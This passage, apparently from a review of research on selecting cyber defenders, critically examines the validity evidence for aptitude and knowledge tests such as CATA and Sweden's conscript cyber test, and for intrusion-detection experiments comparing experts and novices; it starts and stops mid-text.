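Some of the other subtests are less similar to an analyst's work. The 2015 design measures risk tolerance with a simulated balloon. Test takers earn more with each pump, but lose their earnings if the balloon bursts. Creativity questions typically give three words, such as "sun", "house" and "moon", and ask for a fourth that goes with all of them ("light"). A questionnaire measures need for closure, the desire for a definite answer.

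### How far the subtests overlap

CATA's designers wanted it to predict more than a general intelligence test does. They left out verbal ability because the ASVAB or an interview already covers it. But Bunting's slides list general intelligence as the measure of critical thinking, and the AFQT already measures general intelligence in every recruit. Much of what CATA adds would therefore have to come from the job-specific subtests, which can add something only if they measure something different from the core.

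O'Rourke and colleagues gave 161 young adults a paper-folding test from the core, Shapebuilder, and Spatial Integration, which is the subtest for modelling how a program runs. In the paper-folding test, people imagine punching a hole in a folded sheet and choose the picture that shows the sheet unfolded. In Spatial Integration, three screens appear for two seconds each, and each shows the relative position of two of four pictures. The first might show an apple to the left of a pear, the second the pear above a plum, and the third a cherry to the left of the plum. The test taker then picks the complete arrangement from eight diagrams.

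In that order, each new screen connects to the one before, and people chose correctly 67% of the time. Swapping the last two screens makes the question harder because the cherry and the plum appear before they connect to anything else. Accuracy fell to 52%, still far above the 12% expected from guessing.

Scores on the easier Spatial Integration questions correlated at 0.60 with paper folding, 0.44 with Shapebuilder, and 0.50 with the harder Spatial Integration questions. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects it for unreliability. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.75 × 0.86), or 0.75, with paper folding and 0.50/√(0.75 × 0.56), or 0.77, with the harder questions. The easier questions were therefore almost as strongly related to paper folding as to the harder questions on the same test.

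This suggests that at least one subtest meant to be job-specific largely measures the same thing as the core tests. The harder questions overlapped less with paper folding, but their reliability was only 0.56. O'Rourke and colleagues suspect that people used shortcuts on them, such as remembering where two of the pictures went and choosing a diagram that matched. The experiment didn't include the anomaly detection or vigilance tests, which matter most for defenders, and it didn't measure performance at any cyber task.

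### Haystack's claims

Haystack Solutions, a company that grew out of the University of Maryland, launched CATA commercially in 2021. In its press release, which My TechDecisions published as *U.S. DoD Identified Elite Cyber Talent With 95%+ Accuracy Using Haystack Solutions* (2021), the company promises to predict success with "uncanny precision". It says the university tested hundreds of people from the Navy, the Air Force, West Point and Special Operations Command. The main results it reports are that CATA correctly classified 97% of the elite performers on an Air Force course (those with a course average of at least 90%) and distinguished highly skilled Air Force cyber personnel from untrained ones with 84% accuracy.

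The 97% is a hit rate, and the release doesn't include the false-alarm rate. Suppose 30 of 100 students are elite. A test that selects 29 of them has a hit rate of 97%, but if it also selects 50 of the other 70, only 37% of the students selected will be elite.

The 84% is harder to interpret. If the two groups were the same size and their scores followed bell curves with equal spread, the average skilled person would have to score about two standard deviations above the average untrained person. That is a large gap for a test on which, according to the same release, prior experience gives no advantage. The skilled group may have had more aptitude to begin with, since the Air Force had already selected them on other tests. The groups may also have differed in size. If 84% of the participants were skilled, calling everyone skilled would be 84% accurate. And if the researchers chose their scoring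 formula using the same people they then classified, the figure would overstate the test's accuracy for new candidates.

The release also describes six clusters of test takers and reports that cluster membership was related to course results. One cluster, the "creative thinkers", scored low on many of the tests but did well on Pattern Vigilance and two questionnaires. They were apparently well suited to cyber jobs. If people who score low on many of the tests can also be talented, it is hard to say what result would count against the battery. Questionnaires are also easier to fake than puzzles.

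Bunting was Haystack's chief technology officer, a co-inventor of CATA and a director at the university laboratory associated with the research. These roles make independent replication more important, though they don't make the results wrong.

### What a full validation would have to show

No full validation of CATA appears to be public. Campbell's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists papers and posters on the test's design and on particular subtests, but no published study of how well the whole battery predicts performance. Readers must ask for details of technical reports. The team wrote a report in 2017 on aptitude for Air Force cyber warfare training, so better evidence than Haystack's press release may exist.

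Without published correlations, nobody outside the project can judge CATA's incremental validity or even how well it predicts course grades. Saner and colleagues, from the same research centre, found that existing enlistment tests already predicted several outcomes of the Air Force course, so CATA would have to improve on those tests.

The model's two axes need their own validation study. If the model is right, anomaly detection and vigilance scores should predict performance better among defenders than among attackers, and creativity scores should predict it better among attackers. If every subtest predicts performance in both jobs about equally well, a single total score would be enough, and there would be little reason to steer people towards one job or the other. The study would need a good outcome measure for each job. Course grades wouldn't be enough, because trainee attackers and defenders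 often study much of the same material.

### Britain's test and the SANS test

Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own battery, the Defence Cyber Aptitude Test, for finding potential cyber specialists among serving personnel. Lif and colleagues report that IBM developed it and that it includes five cognitive and eight behavioural measures. *Searching for cyber aptitude from within the armed forces* (2017), an earlier account by the designers, lists nine personality traits.

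The designers held 27 interviews and eight focus groups. Secrecy rules kept them out of the workplace and prevented the specialists from explaining much of what they did, so they had to rely largely on analogies. The resulting battery takes most people less than 50 minutes. It includes an adaptive test of logical, numerical and verbal reasoning that the British Army already used in recruitment, and two tests closer to cyber work.

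In the fault-finding test, candidates see an input, a chain of functions written in picture code, and an output, and identify any faults. For example, the first function might reverse the order of the symbols, and the second might turn circles into stars. Triangle, circle, square should then come out as square, star, triangle. If the output is triangle, star, square, the first function has failed. The checking test shows islands joined by bridges. Each island is labelled with its number of bridges, and candidates look for wrong labels. The time limit is a generous 12 minutes for 13 questions, because the designers wanted to measure a systematic approach rather than speed.

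The two tests had item-based reliabilities of at least 0.87 and 0.73. The designers collected norms from 262 people and later from another 150. These norms show how a candidate compares with others, but not whether high scorers do better at the job. An independent validation had yet to be done when the designers wrote their account. Five years later, Lif and colleagues found little public information about the test's validity.

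The SANS Institute, a US security training company, sells a two-hour test called Cyber Talent Enhanced, which Waage and Morris describe as half aptitude questions and half skills questions. Fewer than 20 soldiers from the Army's network defence specialty took it in 2013, and about 40 people took it in 2014. Scores on the test correlated positively with scores on SANS's incident handler certification exam, and the correlation was stronger than for the ASVAB composite used for comparison.

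SANS kept the data private, and Waage and Morris give no correlations. Even a correlation of 0.50 among 40 people would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.70, too wide for a convincing comparison with another test. The outcome also favoured the SANS test. Its skills questions and the certification exam were both based on SANS training, so someone who already knew that material would do well on both, whatever their aptitude.

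### Potential and present skill

The argument for aptitude tests is that they can find people whom other methods miss. Army officials were trying out several in 2015, and Military Times' *Psychological tests help ID future cyber warriors* (2015) reports that experts hoped to find soldiers who had a talent for cyber work without knowing it.

The CATA team found some support for this argument in a survey of students and other local people, *Cyber knowledge is here, but not evenly distributed* (2017). People who had studied computer science, called themselves gamers or were academically able tended to know the most about cyber security. The top quarter of scorers on knowledge was less diverse than the top quarter on ability, so selecting on knowledge alone would produce a narrower group. The survey didn't test whether the able people this excluded would have made good defenders.

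Tests like CATA measure potential, which is useful to an army that can spend a year or more training recruits. But an experienced analyst with average scores may immediately recognise an attack in a network log that a newcomer with excellent vigilance and pattern recognition would still have to learn to spot. Dawson and Thomson (2018), in *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce*, cite interviews with twelve professionals which suggest that intrusion detection depends heavily on knowledge of the particular network. Tests like CATA deliberately exclude such knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that somebody can defend a network today.

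## Sweden's test for conscript cyber soldiers

The US Cyber Test measures recruits' existing knowledge, which CATA deliberately leaves out. Sweden's Cyber Test for Future Soldiers has one subtest for computing knowledge and another for cognitive ability, so researchers can compare how well each predicts the same people's results. The Swedish Armed Forces first used the test in 2020 to choose conscripts for the new role of cyber soldier. The role was still vaguely defined, but Lif and colleagues, who evaluated the test for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, expected its duties to include detecting intrusions and assessing vulnerabilities.

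As part of their training, conscripts take theory courses at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. Those who pass earn about 30 credits, according to *Cyber Conscription*, a comparison of six countries (Hurt and Sõmer, 2021). That is roughly one term of full-time study.

### From 100,000 conscripts to 27

About 100,000 young people filled in an online form about their health, schooling, personality and attitudes. Around 15,000 went on to general tests of fitness, eyesight, hearing and cognitive ability. Only 62 took the cyber test, all of whom had done extremely well on the earlier tests. Recruiters chose 30 of the 62, and 27 finished the training.

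By then, the 27 graduates had similar scores on the general enlistment test. The test is scored from 1 to 9, on a type of scale that normally has a standard deviation of about two points. The standard deviation in the whole population was 2.25 times that of the graduates, so theirs must have been around 0.9 points.

### Two kinds of question

The cyber test is a three-hour, multiple-choice test on paper. Its 36 knowledge questions fall into six parts: general computing (such as binary numbers), security (encryption), networks (addresses), operating systems (how they manage memory), programming (syntax) and web technology (HTML). Like the developers of the US test, Lif and colleagues expected knowledge to be a sign of motivation. They also thought complete beginners might struggle to keep up with the training.

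The 38 ability questions fall into four parts. Reasoning includes working out a rule from examples, mathematics includes arithmetic, and error identification includes spotting differences in code. The fourth part, analytical ability, covers things like impulsivity. The questions are secret, but tests of impulsivity often use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost 11 kronor together, and the notebook costs 10 kronor more than the pen. The pen costs half a krona, but many people first think it costs one krona.

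The developers made the ability questions harder than those on the general enlistment test, because only people who had done well on that test would take them. Two of the questions were still too easy, as all 62 candidates answered them correctly, and one question in each subtest had a slightly negative correlation with the subtest score.

### Which scores predicted course results

Lif and colleagues averaged each graduate's course scores and compared the averages with the test scores from before the training. The table adds conventional 95% intervals for a group of 27.

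| Predictor | Correlation with course scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General enlistment test | 0.22 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Ability subtest | 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Knowledge subtest | 0.12 | −0.27 to 0.48 |
| Both subtests, averaged | 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.75 |

The ability subtest predicted course scores better alone than when averaged equally with the knowledge subtest, which had little connection with the scores.

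The reason the ability subtest did so much better than the general enlistment test is less clear. It may measure abilities that matter in cyber work and that the general test misses. Or it may measure much the same thing with harder questions, which spread out people who all score near the top of the easier test. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.61 among the 62 candidates, and Lif and colleagues estimate 0.80 for the whole population. They warn that the overlap shouldn't grow further. To settle the question, researchers could give candidates an equally hard reasoning test with no cyber content and see whether the cyber subtest still adds anything.

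A new version of the general enlistment test has since been introduced, in May 2025, with two subtests each for logical, verbal and visuospatial ability, according to the Swedish Defence University's *Follow-up of the enrolment test (I-test)*. The university plans to study by 2029 how well the new version predicts performance. If it is better at distinguishing between strong candidates, the cyber test will add less to it.

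### How much depends on the corrections

Lif and colleagues also estimated what the correlations would be if every conscript had taken the tests and gone through the training. For the general enlistment test, whose spread in the population they knew, the corrected correlation was 0.45. The population spread for the cyber test is unknown because only a small, highly selected group has taken it. They therefore tried three ratios of population spread to graduate spread: 1, which assumes the two spreads are equal; 1.17, the ratio observed between the 62 candidates and the 27 graduates; and 2.25, the ratio for the general test.

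| Predictor | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.17 | Ratio of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General enlistment test (ratio always 2.25) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ability subtest | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Knowledge subtest | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Both subtests, averaged | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| General test plus both subtests | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The study's main result uses the middle ratio. The general test alone accounts for 20% of the variation in course scores (0.45 squared), and adding the cyber test raises this to 34% (0.58 squared). With a ratio of 1, the two tests together account for 28%.

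With a ratio of 2.25, the published figure of 0.74 means that 55% of the variance is explained, but 0.74 must be a mistake. The two subtests already reach 0.81 without the general test, and adding a predictor to the best possible combination cannot make the prediction worse. The usual formula for combining two predictors gives about 0.83, or just under 70% of the variance. The cyber test might therefore add 8 percentage points or nearly 50, depending on a spread of scores that nobody has measured. The highest figures are hard to believe, though, because the same assumption gives a correlation of 0.94 for the general test and the ability subtest together, far above anything else in research on selection.

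The headline result also mixes two groups, because it combines estimates of the general test's correlation among all conscripts and the cyber test's correlation among only the 62 candidates. The recruiters were choosing among those 62, so it makes more sense to correct both correlations to that group. The general test's correlation is then about 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation, and adding the cyber test still brings the total to 34%. By this calculation, the cyber test was more useful to the recruiters than the headline result suggests, and the general test added nothing once they had the cyber scores.

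Adding the cyber test probably does improve prediction over the general test alone. In the uncorrected data, it raised the share of variation explained from 5% to 27%. If the cyber test added nothing, a gain that large would occur by chance in only about 1% of samples of this size. The size of the gain is much less certain. After correction, adding the cyber test raised the correlation by 0.13. Adding the US Cyber Test to the AFQT raised it by only 0.05 before correction and 0.02 after, but the AFQT alone was a far better predictor than the Swedish general test.

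### Whether knowledge matters

The correlation of 0.12 is too imprecise to show that computing knowledge doesn't matter. Its interval runs up to 0.48, which includes the uncorrected correlation of 0.37 between the US Cyber Test and course grades. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 27 people would have only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant result.

Even the contrast between knowledge and ability is less certain than it looks. A standard test of the difference between 0.61 and 0.12 gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on how strongly the two subtests were correlated among the 27 graduates, so the difference may not be significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

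The way officers chose conscripts for the test may also have hidden an effect of knowledge. In *Från få till fler* ("From Few to More"), Ekman, Dannberg and Palmqvist (2026), all former cyber soldiers, studied why so few women become cyber soldiers. They surveyed 11 of the officers who decide which conscripts go on to the cyber tests. The officers gave most weight to a conscript's interest in the role, followed by knowledge of IT, technology and programming. If officers did the same in 2020, people who knew very little about computers seldom reached the test.

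Choosing people on a combined score can also make knowledge look unimportant even if it helps. Suppose that knowledge and ability each count for up to 10 points, and candidates need 14 in total. Someone with 5 for knowledge needs at least 9 for ability, while someone with 9 for knowledge needs only 5. Among those who get in, the people who know less will therefore tend to be more able, and their ability will make up for their lack of knowledge in the courses. The Swedish recruiters used a combined score, and according to Ekman and colleagues, knowledge and practical skills made up about two-thirds of it when the training began.

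Prior knowledge may also matter less in Sweden because the training supplies it. Finland's cyber conscripts have little time for theory and learn mostly on the job, and Hurt and Sõmer report that they therefore need cyber security skills before they start. Sweden can take able beginners and give them a term of university courses. If the courses work, knowledge beforehand should correlate only weakly with results afterwards, so a low correlation doesn't show whether defenders need knowledge on the job.

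Finally, three of the 30 people did not finish the course, so they have no course scores. If any of them dropped out because they knew too little to keep up, the correlation leaves out the clearest cases of knowledge making a difference.

### Scores 15 months apart

The correlation of 0.60 between the graduates' overall scores before and after training has a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.80. *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior across the life course* reports a higher correlation, 0.81, for an older Swedish conscription test of intelligence that 107 men retook after one to three years. Lif and colleagues call their correlation of 0.60 mediocre and suspect that guessing and outside factors, such as a bad night's sleep, contributed substantially to it.

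Correcting for range restriction would raise the 0.60 to 0.66 if the ratio is 1.17 and to 0.86 if it is 2.25. The cyber test could therefore be about as stable as an ordinary intelligence test, but only if its scores vary far more in the general population than in the group tested.

Training probably changed the rankings too. Scores for general computing knowledge correlated at 0.61 between the two sittings, but the correlations for security, networks, operating systems and programming were between 0.21 and 0.35. The training covered computers, networks and security, so people who started behind could catch up. With only about six questions in each part, a few lucky guesses would also affect the rankings. The ability subtest had a correlation of 0.57. Changes in that ranking are harder to attribute to training, because a year of computing courses shouldn't much change who is good at arithmetic.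 Motivation may have played a part, since the graduates were no longer competing for a place.

Error identification is the part of the ability subtest most like detecting an intrusion. Experts told Lif and colleagues that noticing errors matters when reading log files, and error detection had a modest correlation with supervisors' ratings in the study of 139 cyber security workers. But scores on this part correlated at only 0.17 with the subtest as a whole, so the subtest must predict course scores mostly by measuring reasoning, mathematics and analytical ability.

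Lif and colleagues attribute this partly to questions of the wrong difficulty, and say the questions may also have failed to measure the ability. However, the scores correlated at 0.48 between the two sittings, compared with 0.40 for reasoning. The questions seem to measure something fairly stable that differs from reasoning, and it might be useful in detection work even if it doesn't help in a university course.

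### The practical test and later intakes

The 62 candidates also took a practical test, which Lif and colleagues mention but don't evaluate. Ekman and colleagues, who interviewed someone involved in the cyber tests since 2020, describe it as a test of hands-on cyber skills. At first, ability, knowledge and practical skills each counted for a third of the final score. Ability now counts for half, and knowledge and practical skills together make up the other half. This change fits the results from the first intake, but Ekman and colleagues explain it as a way to let different kinds of people pass. The developers review every question each year.

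The practical test seems to depend heavily on experience. Ekman and colleagues surveyed women who had completed the training, and half of them thought they must have got in because of the theoretical part of the testing. They felt the practical part had gone much worse because they had little technical background. They still finished the training, which suggests that some people who do badly on a hands-on test can learn the skills, but the survey couldn't include anyone the test had kept out.

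Former cyber soldiers of both sexes also consider prior knowledge relatively unimportant. In a survey of their alumni association, members rated 23 qualities by their importance for becoming a good cyber soldier and picked the five most important. They most often picked problem-solving, the ability to learn and curiosity. Nobody picked prior knowledge of IT or cyber security. On a scale of 1 to 7, every kind of prior knowledge had an average rating of 3.1 or less, compared with 4.7 for all the qualities together. Slightly under 40% of those asked replied, and all of them had been admitted through tests in which knowledge and practical skills made up at least half of the score. People who have never trained alongside a complete beginner may underestimate how much their own knowledge helped.

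About 100 people a year now take the cyber tests, for around 60 places. Ekman and colleagues point out that almost 6,000 people a year meet the formal requirements, so enrolment officers do most of the selecting, in short interviews. Among those who met the requirements, women were less than a quarter as likely as men to take the tests. Of the 15 women who took them over three years, 8 passed, close to the overall pass rate of about 60%.

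Testing so few people wastes much of a good test's value. If the combined score correlates at 0.5 with later performance, picking the best 60 from 100 randomly chosen eligible people would raise average performance by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with picking at random. Choosing them from all 6,000 would raise it by about 1.3. The real 100 aren't a random group, and testing thousands of people for three hours each would be expensive, but testing even a few hundred more would make the test considerably more useful.

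### Exercises and service

The ability subtest is the better predictor of course scores, but Lif and colleagues may well be right that knowledge would better predict ratings or exercise results. In an exercise, nobody explains beforehand what a suspicious network connection looks like, so a defender who already knows has an advantage. But the relevant knowledge would be what the soldiers know by the time of the exercise, and scores from before the training are a poor guide to that. For most technical subjects, those scores barely predicted how the same people would rank 15 months later.

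Lif and colleagues planned to follow cyber soldiers through selection, training and service over about five years, and hoped to add ratings, exercise results and career progress. They warned that secrecy might prevent it. No validity figures for later intakes appear to be public. Ekman and colleagues say only that the training produces good cyber soldiers every year, which isn't evidence that the test selected the right people.

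Cyber soldiers take various individual tests at the end of their service, so the armed forces may already have better outcome data than course scores. Three intakes of 60 would provide about 180 people. If the correlation for knowledge were still 0.12, the 95% interval would run from −0.03 to 0.26, which would rule out a correlation as high as the American 0.37.

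## Security knowledge in simulated intrusion detection

Military researchers have checked knowledge tests like Sweden's only against training results. A few experiments come closer to a defender's work by having people who know a lot or a little about security look for attacks in simulated network activity.

### Judging events and judging attacks

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, built a simplified intrusion detection system and compared people with and without security knowledge. According to Roden, participants first answered a questionnaire on their theoretical and practical knowledge of networks and information security and their experience with intrusion detection systems. They then watched sequences of 20 network events, with a new event every ten seconds. Each event came with a short description and any alert from the system.

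In four of the five scenarios, an attacker defaced a website, ran a sniffer (a program that records passing traffic), overwhelmed a service so that nobody could use it, or stole confidential data. The fifth contained no attack. Participants judged which events were malicious and whether the sequence as a whole was an attack.

People who knew more about security recognised more of the individual malicious events and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. Knowledge made less difference when they judged a whole sequence of events. However, the experts could distinguish one type of attack from another, unlike the novices.

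Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that an accurate verdict also requires situated knowledge, or familiarity with the particular network. Suppose a web server starts running a file-transfer program. An expert knows that an intruder could use it to steal data, but an administrator could also use it to upload new pages. Only someone who knows the network can say whether its administrators work that way.

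This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't seem to have tested it, because the two groups differed in general knowledge and nobody had worked on the simulated network. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden go further and summarise the result as showing that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did. A direct test would give half the experts and half the novices time to study the network's normal traffic beforehand, then compare all four groups.

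The study may also have missed a real difference in verdicts, because each participant gave only one verdict for every 20 events. And if the five scenarios came up equally often, a participant with no security knowledge could be right 80% of the time by always answering "attack".

### Students and professionals in Sudan

*Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection* (Saeed, 2024) reports a very similar experiment with 35 students at Al Neelain University in Sudan and 40 security professionals. Saeed defined expertise by occupation and confirmed that the groups differed in knowledge with a 50-item questionnaire adopted from Ben-Asher and Gonzalez. 90% of the professionals but only 25% of the students knew the difference between a passive intrusion detection system, which only raises alerts, and a reactive one, which also acts on them. The professionals scored close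 to the maximum, especially on theory, so the questionnaire would be little help in choosing among professionals.

Seven of the 20 events in an attack were malicious. On average, the professionals flagged 55% of the malicious events (3.9 of 7) and 15% of the harmless ones (2.0 of 13), while the students flagged 44% (3.1) and 18% (2.3). This advantage is small, given that most of the professionals had more than a year's experience and some had more than ten. It came from the data theft and sniffer scenarios, though the difference in the sniffer scenario was not quite statistically significant. The professionals did no better than the students in the scenarios with defaced websites and overwhelmed services.

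Saeed's main significance tests treat every event as separate evidence, although each person judged dozens of events. In a stricter test that counted people instead of events, the difference in hit rates might still be significant, but the three-point difference in false-alarm rates might not be.

The professionals' final verdicts were no more accurate than the students'. Both groups were more likely to declare an attack when they had identified more malicious events, but the students were more willing than the professionals to do so after identifying only a few. Saeed measured the number of events identified, not how quickly people decided.

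One reason may be that professionals can think of more innocent explanations, such as routine maintenance on the web server, and so wait for more evidence. That caution makes sense on a real network, where attacks are rare, but it was a poor strategy here. Saeed analysed 610 sequences containing 12,200 events, of which 3,829 were malicious, enough for 547 attacks. About 90% of the sequences were therefore attacks, and participants earned a point for each correct verdict. The students' readiness to declare an attack suited this scoring but would cause many false alarms on a real network.

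The two groups also took different tests, which confounds the comparison. The students watched ten scenarios in a computer laboratory, and the professionals watched three online. Saeed says the professionals' scenarios involved more advanced attacks, although the results compare both groups on the same four attack types. Harder scenarios and the students' extra practice would both hide some of the professionals' advantage. If the professionals looked things up while working online, that could have exaggerated their advantage. The professionals also finished faster (25 minutes against 60), which Saeed attributes to their expertise, but they had less than a third as many scenarios to watch.

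More fundamentally, the reported numbers of judgements don't match the sample sizes. If 35 students each watched ten sequences of 20 events and 40 professionals each watched three, the students would have made 7,000 judgements and the professionals 2,400. Saeed reports 11,000 and 1,200, which would fit 55 students and 20 professionals. The completion times and the four attack types are also the same as those in Roden's account of the 2015 experiment. Until somebody explains the mismatched counts and the overlap with Roden's account, the study shouldn't count as an independent replication, and its hit and false-alarm rates remain uncertain.

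### What analysts know about their own networks

Fieldwork shows more clearly what local knowledge consists of. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009), in *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, interviewed 11 people who worked with intrusion detection systems, held two group interviews with six analysts each, followed a mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. Their interviewees' workplaces ranged from universities to defence contractors. All of them already knew at least one intrusion detection system and talked about their own networks, so the study has no novices and no shared scenario for comparing people.

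Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi's *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009) distinguishes domain expertise, which covers networking and security in general, from situated expertise, which is specific to one organisation. Their earlier paper, *I know my network*, made much the same distinction between common and situated expertise.

Some local knowledge is simple, such as what software each machine runs. An analyst who knows this can immediately dismiss an alert about an attack designed for Microsoft's web server if the target is a Linux machine running different software. Other local knowledge is about what is normal on a network. One interviewee, who told the researchers "I can tell if something is going on, I know the network," kept a list of alerts scrolling in the corner of a screen. This analyst took more than a few alerts a minute as a sign of trouble, but knew that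 other networks routinely produce 200 a minute.

Knowledge of a particular network is hard to pass on, and even a well-qualified new analyst can't get all of it from a network diagram. Goodall and colleagues found that analysts kept this knowledge almost entirely in their heads, although several thought a database would help. Organisations rarely had an up-to-date record of what each server was for, because people kept moving, replacing and reusing machines. Analysts gained much of their knowledge by adjusting the detection system to stop pointless alerts, which showed them how their network behaved.

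This evidence is limited because the analysts were describing their own skill. They all considered local knowledge important, and they may be right, but an analyst who misses an intrusion may never find out. One said that, as far as they knew, none of the alerts from their two systems had ever been a real attack. That analyst has therefore had almost no practice at recognising one.

Familiarity with a system can also go out of date, which can mislead an analyst who relies on memory. Goodall and colleagues combined real events from the interviews into a typical day for an invented analyst, who had helped set up the company's email server. During an attack, the analyst discovers that the server is missing an available patch and that somebody recently changed its settings so that it no longer sends copies of its logs to another machine.

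### Investigating a ransomware attack

General expertise seems to matter more when the evidence would be suspicious on any network. For *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification*, Lugo, Juozapavicius and colleagues (2025) collected 49 responses to an interactive questionnaire at Amber Mist 2022, a cyber exercise run by the Lithuanian Armed Forces. They measured expertise on a proficiency scale from the US National Institutes of Health, which runs from "fundamental awareness" to "expert", and compared novices, technicians and experts. Participants presumably rated themselves, since the questionnaire was anonymous.

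Every participant played a system administrator at the same fictional company. The simulation began with a phone call from an employee, who reported corrupted files and a customer database that wouldn't open. Participants then saw logs, error messages and lists of files. At each stage, they could investigate further, call a colleague, report to the head of information security or give up. There were more than 200 possible routes through the simulation, so participants didn't all see the same evidence.

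The logs show that an attacker guessed a password at 3:43 a.m., copied the customer database and returned that afternoon to take over the server. The attacker then planted a malicious shortcut on Peter's machine. When the administrator opened the folder to investigate, the shortcut leaked the administrator's password in scrambled form. The attacker unscrambled it and used it to spread ransomware, which reached the backups.

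The researchers marked each report out of 3, giving half a point for each of six findings, such as the weak password or the attacker's address. The average score was only 0.68. Experts averaged 0.68 points more than novices. This difference was large relative to the spread of scores (0.94 standard deviations) but amounted to little more than one extra finding. Technicians scored between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Level of education made no significant difference.

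The result is fragile. The overall test for differences between the three groups was barely significant (p = 0.048). Expertise accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, or about 8% after a standard correction for chance. Experts also wrote about 300 more words than novices, and report length correlated with score at 0.73. Experts may have written more because they understood more, but a longer report is also more likely to mention any one of the six findings. Lugo and colleagues don't report whether experts still outscored novices who wrote equally long reports.

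People who persisted through more steps of the investigation also scored higher, even after controlling for report length. Their confidence didn't predict their score, so asking defenders how sure they are would be a poor way to choose between their accounts of an incident.

None of the participants in this study knew the company's network, but the experts still did better than the novices. Understanding the significance of a ransom note on a backup server or a password-stealing tool in a temporary folder takes little knowledge of the particular network. The participants also knew from the start that something was wrong, so the exercise tested response rather than detection.

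### Writing detection rules

Some defenders also write the rules that decide when a detection system raises an alert. General knowledge had no clear effect in an experiment on this task (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026, *How It's Made*). In two-hour workshops, 60 participants, mostly master's students in cyber security, wrote rules for a warm-up task and three attack scenarios. Three professionals with three to six years of experience did the same exercise for comparison.

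One scenario involved a web page that reveals how a server is configured. A weak rule checks the visitor's request for the page's usual name, so it raises alerts even when the server refuses the request and misses attackers who disguise the name. A better rule checks the server's reply for the page's contents. Participants could test their rules on a few samples of traffic as often as they liked, but the researchers also scored the rules on hidden samples, which were often more complex.

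Teuwen and colleagues measured knowledge with factual questions, such as how a common network protocol keeps packets of data in order, to avoid relying on self-assessments. The scores did not significantly predict how accurate the rules were, how well they followed design guidelines, or how long participants took. The participants' rules caught 59% of the malicious samples on average, compared with 65% for the professionals.

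This suggests that knowledge matters less than one might expect, though it may still be useful. Most of the 60 participants were on similar courses, which narrows the range of knowledge, and all of them had watched a training video based on the professionals' material. A study of 60 people would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times out of three. The instant feedback may also have helped people with less knowledge, since they could keep correcting a rule until it worked on the visible samples. An analyst judging a live alert rarely gets a second try. Three professionals are also too few to show how much experience helps.

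### Moving an expert to an unfamiliar network

General security knowledge seems to help people recognise malicious activity, but a knowledge test doesn't measure what they know about the particular network they are defending. Suppose an analyst who has worked at a university for ten years scores 90% on a security test. If a file server at the university sent a large amount of data to an outside address one night, the analyst would know whether it was the usual backup. On a law firm's unfamiliar network, the knowledge the test measures wouldn't help the analyst tell whether the same traffic was a backup or the theft of client files.

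Suppose the analyst judges 20 suspicious events. Ten mean the same thing on any network, and the other ten depend on local facts. At the university, the analyst gets nine of each right, for a total of 18. On the law firm's network, the analyst still gets nine of the first ten but has to guess at the rest and gets five, for a total of 14. A novice who gets six of the first ten and guesses at the rest scores 11 on either network. The analyst's lead over the novice falls from seven events to three, though neither person's test score has changed.

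The loss would probably vary between experts. An analyst who monitors many customers' networks for a security company may be used to working with little local knowledge, and may lose less than someone who has defended a single network for years. A test of general security knowledge could rank the two equally.

Testing defenders on an invented network puts them all in the position of the analyst at the law firm, unless they get time to learn the network first. A short quiz about the network would show how much they had learned. Questions could cover which machines run web servers, where the backups go and how many alerts an hour are normal.

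## Attention, self-regulation and personality tests on analysts and cadets

Two defenders with the same knowledge of security can perform very differently if one loses track of evidence or gives up early. Several researchers have therefore tested attention, self-control and personality in people who work in cyber security or are training for it. CATA includes attention subtests for similar reasons.

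### Sixteen analysts and forty alerts

*Investigating Cyber Performance* (Cole, 2021) tested 16 people at Purdue University with one to ten years' experience with intrusion detection systems. They worked in an Air Force simulator, where 40 alerts arrived in batches of ten, two minutes apart. An alert was a real threat only if the traffic matched every element of a known attack's signature. To check this, participants had to find four to six pieces of evidence in separate tabs for signatures, network addresses and captured traffic. They had five minutes of practice and no time limit on the task. On average they classified 69% of the alerts correctly, and individual scores ranged from 38% to 95%.

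They also took three cognitive tests. In the first, the Attention Network Test, a row of five arrows appears above or below the centre of the screen, and the participant presses a button to show which way the middle arrow points. An asterisk often appears beforehand, either in the centre, which shows only that the arrows are coming, or in the exact place where they will appear. The orienting score is the difference in reaction time between these two conditions. Someone who takes 560 milliseconds after a central asterisk and 520 after one that marks the place scores 40. Cole treats this as the extra time needed to shift attention, so lower is better. That reading is debatable, because a high score could also mean that the person makes good use of a hint about location.

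The same test also measures alerting, which is the time a person saves by having any warning, and conflict, which is the time lost when the outer arrows point the opposite way from the middle one.

In the switching test, participants judged whether a digit above the centre was odd or even. Occasionally a brighter digit appeared below the centre, and they had to judge whether that one was more or less than five. They took 660 milliseconds on average for the routine judgement and 936 milliseconds when they had to switch (the switching time). The difference of 276 milliseconds is the switch cost. On some trials both digits were equally bright, so participants could choose which to judge. In the third test, they repeated strings of digits forwards or backwards, a standard measure of working memory.

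Higher scores mean slower responses or a larger difference in reaction time, except on the digit tests and the share of free choices. A negative correlation with accuracy means people with lower scores classified more alerts correctly.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Rank correlation with hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | −0.65 | 0.20 |
| Switching time | −0.62 | 0.04 |
| Switch cost | −0.60 | 0.08 |
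| Alerting | 0.23 | −0.52 |
| Conflict | 0.03 | 0.06 |
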